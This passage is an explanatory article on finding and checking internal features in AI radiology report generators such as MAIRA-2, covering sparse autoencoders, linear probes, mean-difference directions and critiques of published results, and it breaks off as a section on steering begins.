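# Finding and checking the internal features behind AI-written radiology reports

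## How a report generator works and what an internal feature is

A radiology report generator is a model that takes a medical image, often with some clinical text, and writes the findings a radiologist would report. A finding is a clinical observation on the image, such as a misplaced tube or a pleural effusion (fluid between the lung and the chest wall). Most current generators join an image model to a large language model. Their developers can see every number inside them but cannot identify the part that represents an effusion, because the numbers were set by training, without anyone assigning them meanings. Interpretability researchers try to find such parts, name them and test whether the names are accurate.

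The practical reason to look for internal features is that the reports contain errors, and a wrong sentence reads just like a right one. Much of the evidence concerns MAIRA-2, a chest X-ray report generator from Microsoft Research. Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues (2024), in *MAIRA-2*, used a language model to compare MAIRA-2's sentences with the radiologist's own report on a public test set, and found that the report supported only 52.9% of them. This measure is harsh because a true observation that the radiologist left out counts against MAIRA-2. On twenty cases from a private hospital dataset, a thoracic radiologist accepted 123 of 135 sentences without edits. Readers can't tell from either figure why a particular sentence was wrong.

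### One chest X-ray through MAIRA-2

Suppose a patient is short of breath and has one frontal chest film. Preprocessing resizes and crops the film to 518 by 518 pixels, and MAIRA-2 divides it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. That gives 37 rows of 37 patches, or 1,369 in total.

An image encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers. The encoder is a version of Rad-DINO, an 87-million-parameter vision transformer (a transformer is a network whose layers let each position in a sequence draw on other positions). In *Exploring scalable medical image encoders beyond text supervision*, Pérez-García, Sharma and colleagues (2024) trained Rad-DINO without report text, by having it fill in hidden patches and match different crops of the same film. Its numbers still reflected some findings. In hand-picked examples, the numbers for a patch over a lung nodule in one patient's film most resembled those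 for the patches over a nodule in another patient's film. For MAIRA-2, Bannur and colleagues retrained the encoder on about 1.4 million images and then froze it, so learning to write reports did not change it.

The adapter, a small four-layer network, then converts each patch's numbers into a vector of 4,096 numbers. This is the length of the vector the language model uses for each token, which in text is usually a word or piece of a word. Each patch then takes one place in the model's input sequence, as a text token does, so one film becomes 1,369 image tokens. The encoder also produces a class token, a single vector that summarizes the whole film, but MAIRA-2 does not use it.

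The image tokens are part of a written prompt, which opens with a statement that the model is an expert radiology assistant. The prompt may also include a side view, an earlier film and the earlier report. It then gives an instruction to describe the findings, followed by three sections from the current study: the Indication (why the patient needs the film), the Technique and the Comparison, with "N/A" where one is missing. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 3,358 tokens per study, including the radiologist's findings text.

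This sequence enters the language decoder, a 32-layer transformer with 7 billion parameters that started as the general-purpose model Vicuna. At the last position, the decoder computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

p(next token | images, prompt, findings text so far)

The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation until the findings are complete. The film affects some tokens more than others. After "small left pleural", the next word is almost certain to be "effusion" whatever the film looks like, and the clinically important choice came a few tokens earlier. Bannur and colleagues trained the adapter and the decoder on 510,848 examples from 226,077 patients, adjusting both to make the next token of the reference text more probable.

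The other inputs can change the findings too. When Bannur and colleagues withheld the side view and the Technique section, the model's F1 for pleural effusion fell from 71.4 to 64.7. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of reported effusions that are real, and recall, the share of real effusions that the model reports. They also suspected that the model relies on the supplied report text instead of making full use of the additional images. So a number inside the decoder that rises with effusions might be responding to the image or to the word "effusion" in an earlier report.

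### The other models in the evidence

Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026) examined three more chest X-ray generators in *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*. RadVLM is a conversational model, and *RadVLM* (2025) describes training dialogues in which later questions build on earlier answers. The version in the 2026 experiments is built on Qwen3-VL-8B, a general vision-language model. LLaVA-Rad, described in *Towards a clinically accessible radiology foundation model* (2024), has 7 billion parameters, and its three training stages take 28 hours in total on eight graphics processors. CheXOne, described by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *A Reasoning-Enabled Vision–Language Foundation Model for Chest X-ray Interpretation*, has 3 billion parameters and can write out its reasoning before it answers.

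Harrison.Rad 1.5 covers plain X-rays of the whole body as well as mammograms. Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) describe the model's training stages in *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* but withhold its architecture, which limits what outsiders can check.

The CT evidence comes from encoders, which turn a scan into numbers. In *Pillar-0*, Agrawal, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder on 86,411 chest CTs, 42,990 abdomen-pelvis CTs, and smaller sets of head CTs and breast MRIs. Merlin, from Blankemeier, Kumar and colleagues (2024), handles abdominal CT. Its image encoder is a convolutional network, which applies small learned filters across the scan, and its training set contained 15,331 CT studies with reports and health-record codes, according to *Efficient Self-Supervised Adaptation of 3D Abdominal Vision-Language Model for Institution-Specific HCC Classification* (2026).

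### Activations, directions and features

An activation is the set of numbers a model computes at one layer and one position for a given input. In MAIRA-2's decoder, each position carries a vector of 4,096 numbers from layer to layer. A layer reads that vector, along with the vectors at earlier positions, computes an update and adds it:

new vector = old vector + update

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. It has 4,096 numbers at each position in each of the 32 layers. An average study has 3,358 positions, which makes about 440 million numbers in total.

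A neuron is a single unit of the network, and its value is one number. Searching for a concept such as an effusion one neuron at a time is broadly ineffective, according to *An X-ray Is Worth 15 Features* (Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues, 2024), because one neuron may fire on many unrelated concepts. The alternative is to look for directions, which are fixed patterns across all the numbers in an activation. A direction can be pictured as an arrow in a space with 4,096 axes. If the arrow has length one, multiplying its numbers by the activation's, entry by entry, and adding the products gives how strongly the activation points along it.

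A feature is a unit or a direction that someone proposes as standing for one concept. The proposal may be wrong, because any direction gives a reading on any film and most directions mean nothing.

Two hypotheses explain why directions might work as features when individual neurons don't. The linear representation hypothesis is that a network represents concepts as directions, and that its activations are sums of parts that can be understood independently. The superposition hypothesis is that a network represents many more concepts than it has axes, so the directions must overlap. The network can still function despite the overlap because any one input involves only a few of the concepts.

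A space with two axes is enough to see how this works. Let three findings share it: pleural effusion, cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). Space their arrows evenly, 120 degrees apart:

- effusion: (1, 0)
- cardiomegaly: (−0.5, 0.87)
- pneumothorax: (−0.5, −0.87)

Each finding on the film adds its arrow to the activation, and a positive reading counts as "present".

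| Findings on the film | Activation | Effusion reading | Cardiomegaly reading | Pneumothorax reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Effusion | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Cardiomegaly | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Effusion and cardiomegaly | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the film shows one finding, the readings are right. With two findings, they are still right but half as strong. With all three, the arrows cancel, so the patient gets the same activation as a healthy one. The first axis, which plays the part of a neuron here, reads −0.5 for both cardiomegaly and pneumothorax, so it can't distinguish them. Editing one finding can also unintentionally change the reading for another. Adding the effusion arrow to the activation for the film with cardiomegaly lowers the cardiomegaly reading from 1 to 0.5.

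A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for many nearly perpendicular directions, so the interference between any two can be small. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that learn a large dictionary of directions, and they are used to try to recover these directions from the activations. It is unclear how well this picture fits radiology models. Bouzid and colleagues raise the possibility that MAIRA-2 represents some concepts in a markedly nonlinear way, in which case no single direction would capture them. The assumption that few concepts occur at once may also fit chest films poorly, since an intensive care film can show several findings and several devices together.

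### Labelled findings and three questions

To check a proposed feature, researchers need X-rays with known findings. Most use MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of de-identified chest X-rays with about 227,800 free-text reports. MAIRA-2's training data included 158,555 examples from MIMIC-CXR, and Bouzid and colleagues searched for features in the model's activations on those same examples. The data-use agreement forbids reproducing MIMIC-CXR's images and reports in publications, so readers of a study often cannot see the X-rays used as evidence for a feature.

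A labelled finding is a finding marked present, absent or uncertain for a study, either by a radiologist or by software that reads the report. Labels taken from reports have the same gaps as the reports. Radiologists write down what bears on the case and leave out much of what is visible, so it is easy to mistake an unmentioned finding for an absent one. Some conditions are rarely mentioned. Pérez-García and colleagues searched the MIMIC-CXR reports for tuberculosis and pulmonary fibrosis and found each in fewer than 1% of them.

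With activations on one side and labelled findings on the other, the work has to answer three questions about any proposed feature:

1. Does the feature track a finding, rising when the finding is present and staying low when it is absent?
2. Is its name right?
3. Does the model use it when it writes the report?

Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. Many patients with a pneumothorax have a chest tube to drain the air, so a feature that responded only to the tube would track labelled pneumothorax quite well, but "pneumothorax" would be the wrong name for it. Whether the model uses a feature is also a separate question, because information can be easy to read from an activation without affecting the written findings. For example, Pérez-García and colleagues could predict patients' sex and age better from Rad-DINO's output than from that of encoders trained with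 report text, though reports generally mention neither.

Neither attention maps, which highlight the parts of a film a model weights most, nor the rationales that some models write before answering can settle any of the three questions. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested maps on yes-or-no questions where the location of the evidence was known, because erasing a finding inside the radiologist's box flipped the model's answer and editing the rest of the film did not. On the dataset where existing methods scored highest, the best attention-only map had an overlap with the box (shared area divided by combined area) of 16%. The best of all 11 existing methods reached 39%, by marking so much of the film that it covered nearly the whole box every time. Even a perfect map identifies a location rather than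 a concept, and the same location can contain both a chest tube and a pneumothorax. *Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues, 2026) tested rationales by changing one clinical detail in a model's own reasoning and counting how often the answer changed to match. In LLaVA-Med, a general medical model, it did so 73.5% of the time when the edited text stood as the model's own preceding words, but 33.3% when the text was labelled as evidence. Zhang and colleagues report that CheXOne's reasoning is factual and causally supports its answers, but CheXOne first learned to reason from text written by a language model that had been given the correct answer and the radiologist's report. Even a rationale that does drive the answer is itself output, and it doesn't identify the activations that produced it.

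## Choosing the layer, the tokens and the text to study

Before looking for features, researchers decide which activations to record by choosing a layer, a set of token positions, and the model's input text. The choice of text matters most because it partly determines whether a feature can respond to words instead of the image.

The decoder never draws on later positions, so a feature can't respond to anything that comes after the place where someone reads it.

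### Four places to read

| Site | Recorded by | What can affect it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image encoder's class token | Abdulaal and colleagues | The film | MAIRA-2's decoder never receives it |
| Pooled image representation after the adapter | Mall and colleagues | The images | One vector stands for the whole input, before any writing |
| Decoder's last prompt token | Mall and colleagues | The images and the whole prompt | One position, just before the report begins |
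| Tokens of the report | Bouzid and colleagues, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues | The images, the prompt and the report so far | A feature may follow the words |

The class token gives the cleanest evidence about the image. Abdulaal and colleagues took it from Rad-DINO and used reports only to name the features they found, so no report text could have activated those features. But MAIRA-2 discards the class token, so a feature found there can't explain a sentence MAIRA-2 wrote.

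Mall and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a labelled finding from activations, on Harrison.Rad 1.5's pooled image representation and, separately, on its decoder's last prompt token. If a probe could detect pneumonia at the last prompt token but not in the image representation, the answer might come from the clinical text, or the decoder might have computed it from the image. The technical report gives one score per finding and doesn't break the scores down by site, so readers can't compare the two.

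The last prompt token is a natural place to read activations because it is the first position that can draw on the entire prompt, but it may be a poor place to intervene. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) gave general vision-language models pictures of things such as a blue banana. They then copied activations at one middle layer from a run on an ordinary yellow banana into the blue-banana run, and checked whether the answer changed from "blue" to "yellow". Copying only the last token's activations changed 0–1% of answers, while copying those at every position changed 60–84%. In most of the models, copying only the image tokens' activations had nearly the same effect as copying them all. Giving a one-word answer about color is very different from writing a radiology report, but the result suggests that a finding can be readable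 at the last prompt token while the model continues to take it from the image tokens.

### Which layer

Bouzid and colleagues recorded MAIRA-2 at layer 15, about halfway through the decoder, because earlier work on language models had found the most abstract features around the middle layers.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) at ten of RadVLM's 36 layers and chose layers 8, 16, 20 and 24 for editing. They rejected the late layers because activations there become very large. The average length of the activation vector is 31 to 128 at the four chosen layers, but 244 at layer 28 and 1,412 at layer 35, so an edit of fixed size would have little effect. Their case against the earliest layers is weaker. They say the SAEs at layers 0 and 4 reconstruct activations poorly, but their table gives those layers cosine similarities of 0.993 and 0.992 (1 means the reconstruction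 points in exactly the same direction as the original), compared with 0.969 to 0.985 for the chosen layers. They also argue that the early layers hold little clinical content, which may be true, but the reconstruction figures aren't evidence of it. They left out layer 12 to save computing time, although its SAE was about as good as those at the chosen layers.

They also compared sets of layers on 200 validation studies and report that editing all four layers improved reports more than editing fewer, but they give no figures. This comparison only tests where edits help, and a layer could represent effusions clearly without being a good place to edit.

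Mall and colleagues assigned each finding to the decoder layer where its probe worked best, instead of using one layer for all findings. This allows for findings that become readable at different depths, but picking the best of many layers will inflate the score if the same cases are used to choose the layer and score the probe.

Evidence from general models supports the middle-to-late range, at least for image tokens. In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) connected a frozen image encoder to a frozen 26-layer language model and trained only the adapter between them. They then applied existing SAEs trained on the language model's text activations. Around layer 18, these SAEs began to reconstruct the image tokens well, and the descriptions of the most active features began to match the picture. Unlike this frozen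 language model, MAIRA-2's decoder was trained on images, so the same change may happen earlier or less sharply.

### Which tokens

Bouzid and colleagues ran MIMIC-CXR studies through MAIRA-2 and kept 34.7 million of the roughly 530 million token positions, or about 6.5%. They removed the boilerplate, meaning the opening statement about an expert assistant, the fixed parts of the instruction and the markers between turns. They also removed all but the last token of each image, because earlier tokens reflect only part of the film and they wanted to avoid interpreting an incomplete image. In their example, this reduces a study with three images from 4,348 tokens to 176.

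Only three of those 176 are image tokens. The whole training set averages about 219 tokens per study, again with at most three from images, so nearly 99% of the tokens used to train the SAE came from text positions. Text positions can also carry information about the image, but the banana experiment suggests that the evidence for a small effusion might stay at the patches covering the lower edge of the lung. If it does, this selection of tokens could miss it.

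The few image tokens that remain are also valuable because they come before any case-specific text. In MAIRA-2's prompt, the images precede the earlier report, the Indication and the findings, so a feature that is active at an image token must be responding to an image. Checking which named features are ever active there would be a quick first test.

The choice of tokens also affects which features an SAE learns. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) compared SAEs trained on all tokens, image tokens only and text tokens only in a general-purpose model. All three started from a dictionary learned on the underlying language model. The text-only SAE reconstructed its activations best and stayed closest to that dictionary, while the other two moved further from it, especially in early layers. A selection as heavy in text as MAIRA-2's may therefore favor language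 features over image features.

For RadVLM, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues recorded every token of the report as the model wrote it. They used 3,000 studies, chosen so that rare findings were represented, with reports of up to 512 tokens, which gives at most about 1.5 million positions per layer. Recording every token shows where in a report a feature is active, which sometimes reveals that the feature tracks phrasing. One feature at layer 16 was most active on the run "No pleural effusions. No pulmonary edema. No pneumonia.", and 98% of its activity fell in the second half of the report. They interpret it as marking a stock ending that RadVLM tends to add regardless of what is on the film.

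### Whose report is in the input

The two studies also differ in the source of the findings the model processed. Bouzid and colleagues ran MAIRA-2 on its training sequences, which include the radiologist's reference findings, while Nooralahzadeh and colleagues had RadVLM generate its own findings.

Suppose the radiologist wrote "There is a small left pleural effusion. The heart size is normal." When MAIRA-2 processes the second sentence, the effusion is already in its input as text. A feature active there might reflect fluid on the film or the previous sentence. Checking the feature against labelled findings won't necessarily help, because software usually extracts those labels from the same report. A feature that responded only to the written statement that there is an effusion would match the labels very well, even if someone replaced every film with a blank image.

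Bouzid and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They tried using the findings section to describe the image to the language model that names features, and were surprised that this didn't increase the number of interpretable features. They point out that the input text often already contained some of that description.

With self-written text, the ambiguity remains, but a feature that followed the words would now agree with RadVLM's claims, including the false ones. Self-written text is better for studying errors, because a model that tends to invent effusions has no chance to do so when it is given a correct reference report. Reference text, however, covers findings that the model would have missed, and a model can process a finished report in one pass instead of generating text token by token.

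### Separating the image from the text

An experiment can show whether a given feature responds to the film, the text so far or both. It uses two similar films, one with an effusion and one without, and two versions of the text, one that mentions an effusion and one that doesn't. A researcher runs the model on all four combinations and reads the feature at the same later word each time, such as the "The" that opens the next sentence. Reading it at "effusion" wouldn't work, because only one version of the text contains that word.

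The table shows invented activation strengths for three possible features, all named "pleural effusion".

| Film | Text so far | Image-driven | Text-driven | Driven by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion | Mentions effusion | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Effusion | No mention | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| No effusion | Mentions effusion | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| No effusion | No mention | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In ordinary data the film and the report usually agree, so nearly every study falls in the first or last row, where the three features look identical. The middle rows separate them. Two averages summarize the result:

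image effect = average change in strength when the film changes and the text stays fixed

text effect = average change in strength when the text changes and the film stays fixed

The image-driven feature scores 6 and 0, the text-driven one 0 and 6, and the mixed one 3 and 3. Adding a third text, "There is no pleural effusion", would show whether a text-driven feature responds to any mention of an effusion or only to the claim that one is present.

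Mixed features, which respond to both images and text, are likely to be common. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) compared the features active in LLaVA, a general vision-language model, when it defined a concept from text alone and when it described a picture of the same thing. The two sets overlapped heavily for nearly every concept examined, though the comparison was qualitative. Human raters for *Line of Sight* (2025) judged that the share of mixed features rose with depth in a related model.

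A simpler measure would be the share of a feature's total activation that comes from image inputs, which *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025) calls a modality score. It suits the models in that study because they process images and captions as separate inputs. In a report generator, activation at a text token could come from the image or the text, so classifying features by token position would misclassify those that respond to the image during text generation.

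In practice, it is hard to change the film without changing too much. Swapping in another patient's film also changes the heart, the bones and the devices, and a blank image removes everything. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) adds shuffled patches and a similar-looking image with a different correct answer. The similar-looking image is probably the most useful of these for testing a single finding. Erasing only the lesion is more precise, but *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) found that nine general models still claimed a lesion in 41% to 62% of the erased images, compared with 9% to 31% of images that never had one. Traces of the lesion or other signs of disease nearby may explain some of that gap, and either could also keep a feature active.

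### What researchers have tested so far

No published study appears to have run both halves of this test on a report generator's features. Several have run parts of it, mostly on the generated reports.

*Learning Entity-Informed Token Weights for Local Vision-Language Pretraining in Chest X-rays* (2026) tested whole reports by replacing the film with a blank image and changing no other settings. In its example reports, MAIRA-2 and four other models then described no abnormal findings. So the image influences what MAIRA-2 writes, but this test doesn't identify which features carry that influence. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested yes-or-no questions and found that four systems kept about half of their correct answers when the film was swapped for one with the opposite label.

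Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues (2026) report the result most directly relevant to MAIRA-2's reference text in *ModaLens*. They asked MedGemma-27B, a medical vision-language model from Google, 14 yes-or-no questions about each of 3,199 chest X-ray cases, then swapped the X-ray, usually for another of the same patient. The swap changed 20.94% of answers when the prompt left out the radiologist's report and 4.26% when it included the report. The model's relative preference for "yes" over "no" also moved less with the report present, and the largest difference was for pleural effusion.

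Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues also blocked the model's access to the report's tokens from a chosen layer upward. Blocking from an early layer made the answers more sensitive to the film again, while blocking from layer 32 of 62 or later made no difference. One explanation is that the report's content had already spread to other positions by the middle of the network. If MAIRA-2 works similarly, a reference sentence could influence activations well beyond its own words by layer 15. This extrapolates from answers in one model to features in another, but it is a good reason to suspect that the MAIRA-2 dictionary contains text-driven features.

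Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *PSF-Med*, come closest to the full test on the text side, and they worked with features. They kept the film the same, reworded the question without changing its meaning, and collected 158 cases in which the smaller MedGemma-4B changed its answer. An SAE at layer 17 contained a feature that tracked how the question was framed. Removing its contribution restored 45% of the lost difference between "yes" and "no" on average, and fully reversed 15% of the changed answers. They also tried blank films and swapped films, each of which changed about a third of the answers. Running the full test on MAIRA-2 would mean making both kinds of change, to the question and to the film, and recording the strength of one of the model's named features each time. Outside researchers could do this because Bouzid and colleagues have released the SAE and the feature names.

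## Finding a feature for a known finding from labelled examples

Researchers who know which finding they want can identify a candidate feature most directly from labelled studies. They record one activation per study, separate the studies that show the finding from those that don't, and look for a direction along which the two groups' activations differ. They name the feature after the finding they chose, but it may represent something else.

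### Probes and mean-difference directions

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and turns it into a probability:

p(finding present) = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)

The h's are the activation's numbers, the w's are weights, b is an offset, and σ is a function that converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The usual method, logistic regression, adjusts the weights and the offset to make the training labels as probable as possible, without changing the model under study. The weights form a direction, which becomes the candidate feature.

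In *MedProb*, Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios (2026) trained such probes on the activations of general and medical vision-language models at the last token of multiple-choice questions about medical images. Averaged across three benchmarks, Gemma-4B's written answers were right 57% of the time, while probes on its activations picked the right answer 79% of the time. The probes had the advantage of training on up to 1,000 labelled questions, while Gemma-4B answered without examples.

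A simpler method is to subtract one average from another:

v = (mean activation with the finding − mean activation without it) / length of that difference

score = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + …

This is the mean-difference direction. Unlike logistic regression, it can't reduce the weight of a number that varies for unrelated reasons. But it uses only two averages, so it is less likely to overfit a small sample. Both methods pick up anything that separates the groups, including the chest tubes that often accompany a pneumothorax.

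Suppose an activation has only two numbers and there are six training studies. The three with an effusion give (4, 1), (5, 3) and (3, 2), with a mean of (4, 2). The three without give (1, −1), (−1, 0) and (0, −2), with a mean of (0, −1). The difference between the means is (4, 3), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.8, 0.6). The table shows the results of applying this direction to six new studies.

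| New study | Effusion | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | (5, 2) | 5.2 |
| B | Yes | (3, 1) | 3.0 |
| C | Yes | (1, 2) | 2.0 |
| D | No | (4, −1) | 2.6 |
| E | No | (2, −1) | 1.0 |
| F | No | (0, 0) | 0.0 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive study scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. These six studies make nine positive–negative pairs. The positive study scores higher in every pair except C against D, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. AUROC doesn't depend on how common the finding is or on any cutoff for calling it present.

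Cohen's d measures the gap between the two groups relative to the spread within them:

Cohen's d = (mean positive score − mean negative score) / pooled standard deviation

In the example, Cohen's d is (3.4 − 1.2) / 1.48, or about 1.5. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, this corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.86.

Both measures must be computed on held-out studies, which were not used to choose the direction, because with 4,096 numbers per activation, logistic regression can separate a few hundred training studies almost perfectly, whatever their labels.

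### Ten channels of a CT encoder

The most economical use of these tools comes from CT. Nooralahzadeh, Bogensperger and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Concept Channels in Frozen 3D CT Vision Encoders*, studied Pillar-0, which turns each chest CT into 1,152 numbers. They call each number a channel, and their method a concept channel probe. For each of 18 labelled findings it has four steps, all of which use the same 600 labelled scans from CT-RATE, a public chest CT collection:

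1. Take one channel and compare every scan that has the finding with every scan that doesn't. The channel's win rate is the share of pairs in which the positive scan has the higher number, which is the same as the AUROC of that channel alone. Repeat for all 1,152 channels.
2. Keep the ten channels with the highest win rates.
3. Compute the mean-difference direction using only those ten.
4. Choose a threshold, and call the finding present in any scan that scores at or above it.

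They chose the number of channels using another 800 labelled scans. Ten was the smallest number whose mean AUROC came within 0.005 of the result for all 1,152. The paper calls the method "training-free" because it doesn't update any network weights, but it still relies on 1,400 labelled scans. The ranking favors channels that rise with a finding, so a channel that reliably falls would come last even though it would be just as informative.

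| Method on Pillar-0 | Mean AUROC, CT-RATE (1,564 scans) | Mean AUROC, RadChest-CT (3,630 scans) |
|---|---|---|
| Text prompts, no labels | 0.682 | 0.634 |
| Mean difference, all 1,152 channels | 0.793 | 0.683 |
| Mean difference, ten channels | 0.798 | 0.686 |
| Supervised linear classifier, about 39,000 labelled scans | 0.833 | 0.713 |

Ten channels do as well as all of them here, partly because the mean difference can't discount noisy channels. Keeping only ten raised the score for lung nodules from 0.683 to 0.734. Other scores fell, including those for pleural effusion, from 0.944 to 0.928, and thickening of the walls between the lung's small lobules, from 0.861 to 0.823. The supervised classifier uses the full embedding and does better still, either because it weights the channels better or because it had far more labels. Ten channels are therefore enough for a decent detector, but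 the encoder may store each finding in more than ten.

Even the single best channel averages 0.752, but a channel can track a finding well without being specific to it. Abdulaal and colleagues warned that searching one neuron at a time is broadly ineffective because one neuron may respond to many concepts, and the published channel lists support that concern. Calcification of the arterial wall and of the coronary arteries share nine of their ten channels. Pleural effusion shares six with pericardial effusion, which is fluid around the heart. Channel 897 appears in the lists for five findings, including an enlarged heart and enlarged lymph nodes.

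The RadChest-CT column tests transfer, since Nooralahzadeh and colleagues fitted everything on CT-RATE and applied it unchanged to scans from another institution. In the other direction, from RadChest-CT to CT-RATE, the mean AUROC was 0.726. They also repeated the procedure on Merlin, the abdominal CT encoder, and reached 0.839 across 30 abdominal findings. Only the procedure carried over, because Merlin has its own 512 channels, which they had to rank again with new labels. When they looked for the chest findings in Merlin's channels, they still got 0.733 on CT-RATE, so a finding can be fairly readable in a model that wasn't trained to report it.

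### What zeroing the channels shows

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues go further and claim that the channels are causally necessary. When they set a finding's ten channels to zero and recomputed the probe scores, AUROC fell by an average of 0.0060 for that finding and 0.00003 for the others. They describe this as a roughly 20-fold difference, although the two figures differ by a factor of 200. They also say that the finding's score "collapses", but a loss of 0.006 from an AUROC of about 0.79 is tiny.

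A probe that uses only those ten channels would give every scan a score of zero after the ablation, and its AUROC would drop to 0.5. The loss was small, so the rescored probe must have used other channels too, and was presumably the version that uses all 1,152. If so, the remaining 1,142 channels kept nearly all of the information, which is evidence that the ten are not necessary.

Even a large drop in the probe's performance would be evidence only about the probe, because its score is a sum with one term per channel and zeroing ten channels removes ten terms. The experiment didn't include a report generator, so it can't show whether one would stop mentioning effusions if given the altered embedding.

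A large loss would not show that the information had gone, either. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of an activation that stores the same answer twice, as (y, y). A probe that reads the first number fails when that number becomes zero, but a new probe can read the second number perfectly. Jiang also deleted a probe's direction in small networks that tracked bracket depth or whether a count was odd or even, then trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case checked, for example 0.988 against 0.987.

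Jiang's stronger test deletes one probe direction after another until no linear probe beats chance, then runs the network and compares the drop in accuracy with the drop from deleting the same number of random directions. In two pretrained language models, deleting the probe directions reduced accuracy by 71% and 89% in relative terms, compared with under 3% for random directions. An easy first step for the CT encoder would be to zero the ten channels, rank the others again, and measure how well the next ten detect the finding.

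### Directions in Harrison.Rad 1.5

Mall and colleagues looked for directions inside an actual report generator, in an analysis they call concept tracing. They computed mean-difference directions for 17 chest and 24 musculoskeletal findings, with logistic regression as an alternative, and scored them on held-out data. They kept the two domains separate so that a direction wouldn't simply distinguish chest films from bone films. The chest results were:

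| Type | Chest finding | AUROC | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeleton | Scoliosis | 0.999 | 3.26 |
| Skeleton | Rib fracture | 0.934 | 3.16 |
| Device | Endotracheal (breathing) tube | 0.965 | 2.30 |
| Device | Pacemaker | 0.956 | 2.10 |
| Device | Central venous catheter | 0.897 | 1.54 |
| Soft tissue | Subcutaneous emphysema (air under the skin) | 0.915 | 2.52 |
| Heart | Cardiomegaly | 0.832 | 1.27 |
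| Lungs | Hyperinflation | 0.995 | 3.43 |
| Lungs | Pulmonary edema | 0.853 | 1.46 |
| Lungs | Pneumonia | 0.843 | 1.55 |
| Lungs | Lung collapse | 0.799 | 1.06 |
| Lungs | Ground glass opacity (hazy lung) | 0.791 | 1.04 |
| Lungs | Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) | 0.785 | 1.08 |
| Lungs | Consolidation (filled air spaces) | 0.781 | 1.05 |
| Pleura | Pleural thickening | 0.917 | 1.87 |
| Pleura | Pneumothorax | 0.797 | 1.20 |
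| Pleura | Pleural effusion | 0.776 | 1.08 |

The mean is 0.873 for the chest findings and 0.895 for the musculoskeletal findings, which range from 0.999 for a loose body (a free fragment in a joint) to 0.800 for fracture in general. Among the chest findings, devices and skeletal changes score highest, while the common lung and pleural findings score lowest, with effusion last.

The top scores are hard to judge because the technical report doesn't give the number of films behind them. The rib fracture result is a reason for caution. Its Cohen's d of 3.16 would imply an AUROC of 0.99 if the scores for films with and without a fracture followed bell curves of equal width, but the reported AUROC is 0.934. A small group of positive films with widely scattered scores could produce that mismatch, because it would have little influence on the pooled standard deviation.

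The musculoskeletal scores have another weakness, because that domain covers many body parts. Spondylolisthesis, in which one vertebra slips over another, occurs only in the spine. If the negative films include hands and knees, a direction that only separates spine films from other films would score well. Testing the direction on spine films alone would show whether it detects the slipped vertebra.

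Mall and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between pairs of directions. The average, ignoring sign, was 0.335 for the chest findings and 0.305 for the musculoskeletal findings. Random directions in a space the size of MAIRA-2's would average about 0.01, so these directions overlap far more than random ones would. Atelectasis and consolidation had a similarity of 0.77, and the endotracheal tube and central venous catheter had 0.75. Fracture and spondylosis (wear in the spine) had a similarity of −0.76, which means they pointed in roughly opposite directions. Mall and colleagues conclude that the model organizes findings as a radiologist would.

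The overlap could instead come from the patients, since those in intensive care often have both devices. Suppose the model stores the tube and the catheter as perpendicular arrows, a and b, of equal length. If 60% of films with a tube also show a catheter, compared with 20% of films without a tube, the mean difference for the tube is a + 0.4b. If the same percentages of films with and without a catheter show a tube, the mean difference for the catheter is 0.4a + b. The similarity between those two differences is 0.8 / 1.16, or 0.69, even though the similarity between the underlying arrows is zero. The reported 0.75 may therefore largely reflect which patients were in the dataset. Similarly, the opposition between fracture and spondylosis may partly reflect the difference between limb films and spine films. Comparing films that show exactly one of the two findings would remove much of this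 effect.

### A readable finding may go unused

The main objection to all this work is that a probe can find information the model never uses. Mall and colleagues raise this objection, so they also tested steering by adding the directions to the model's activations while it ran.

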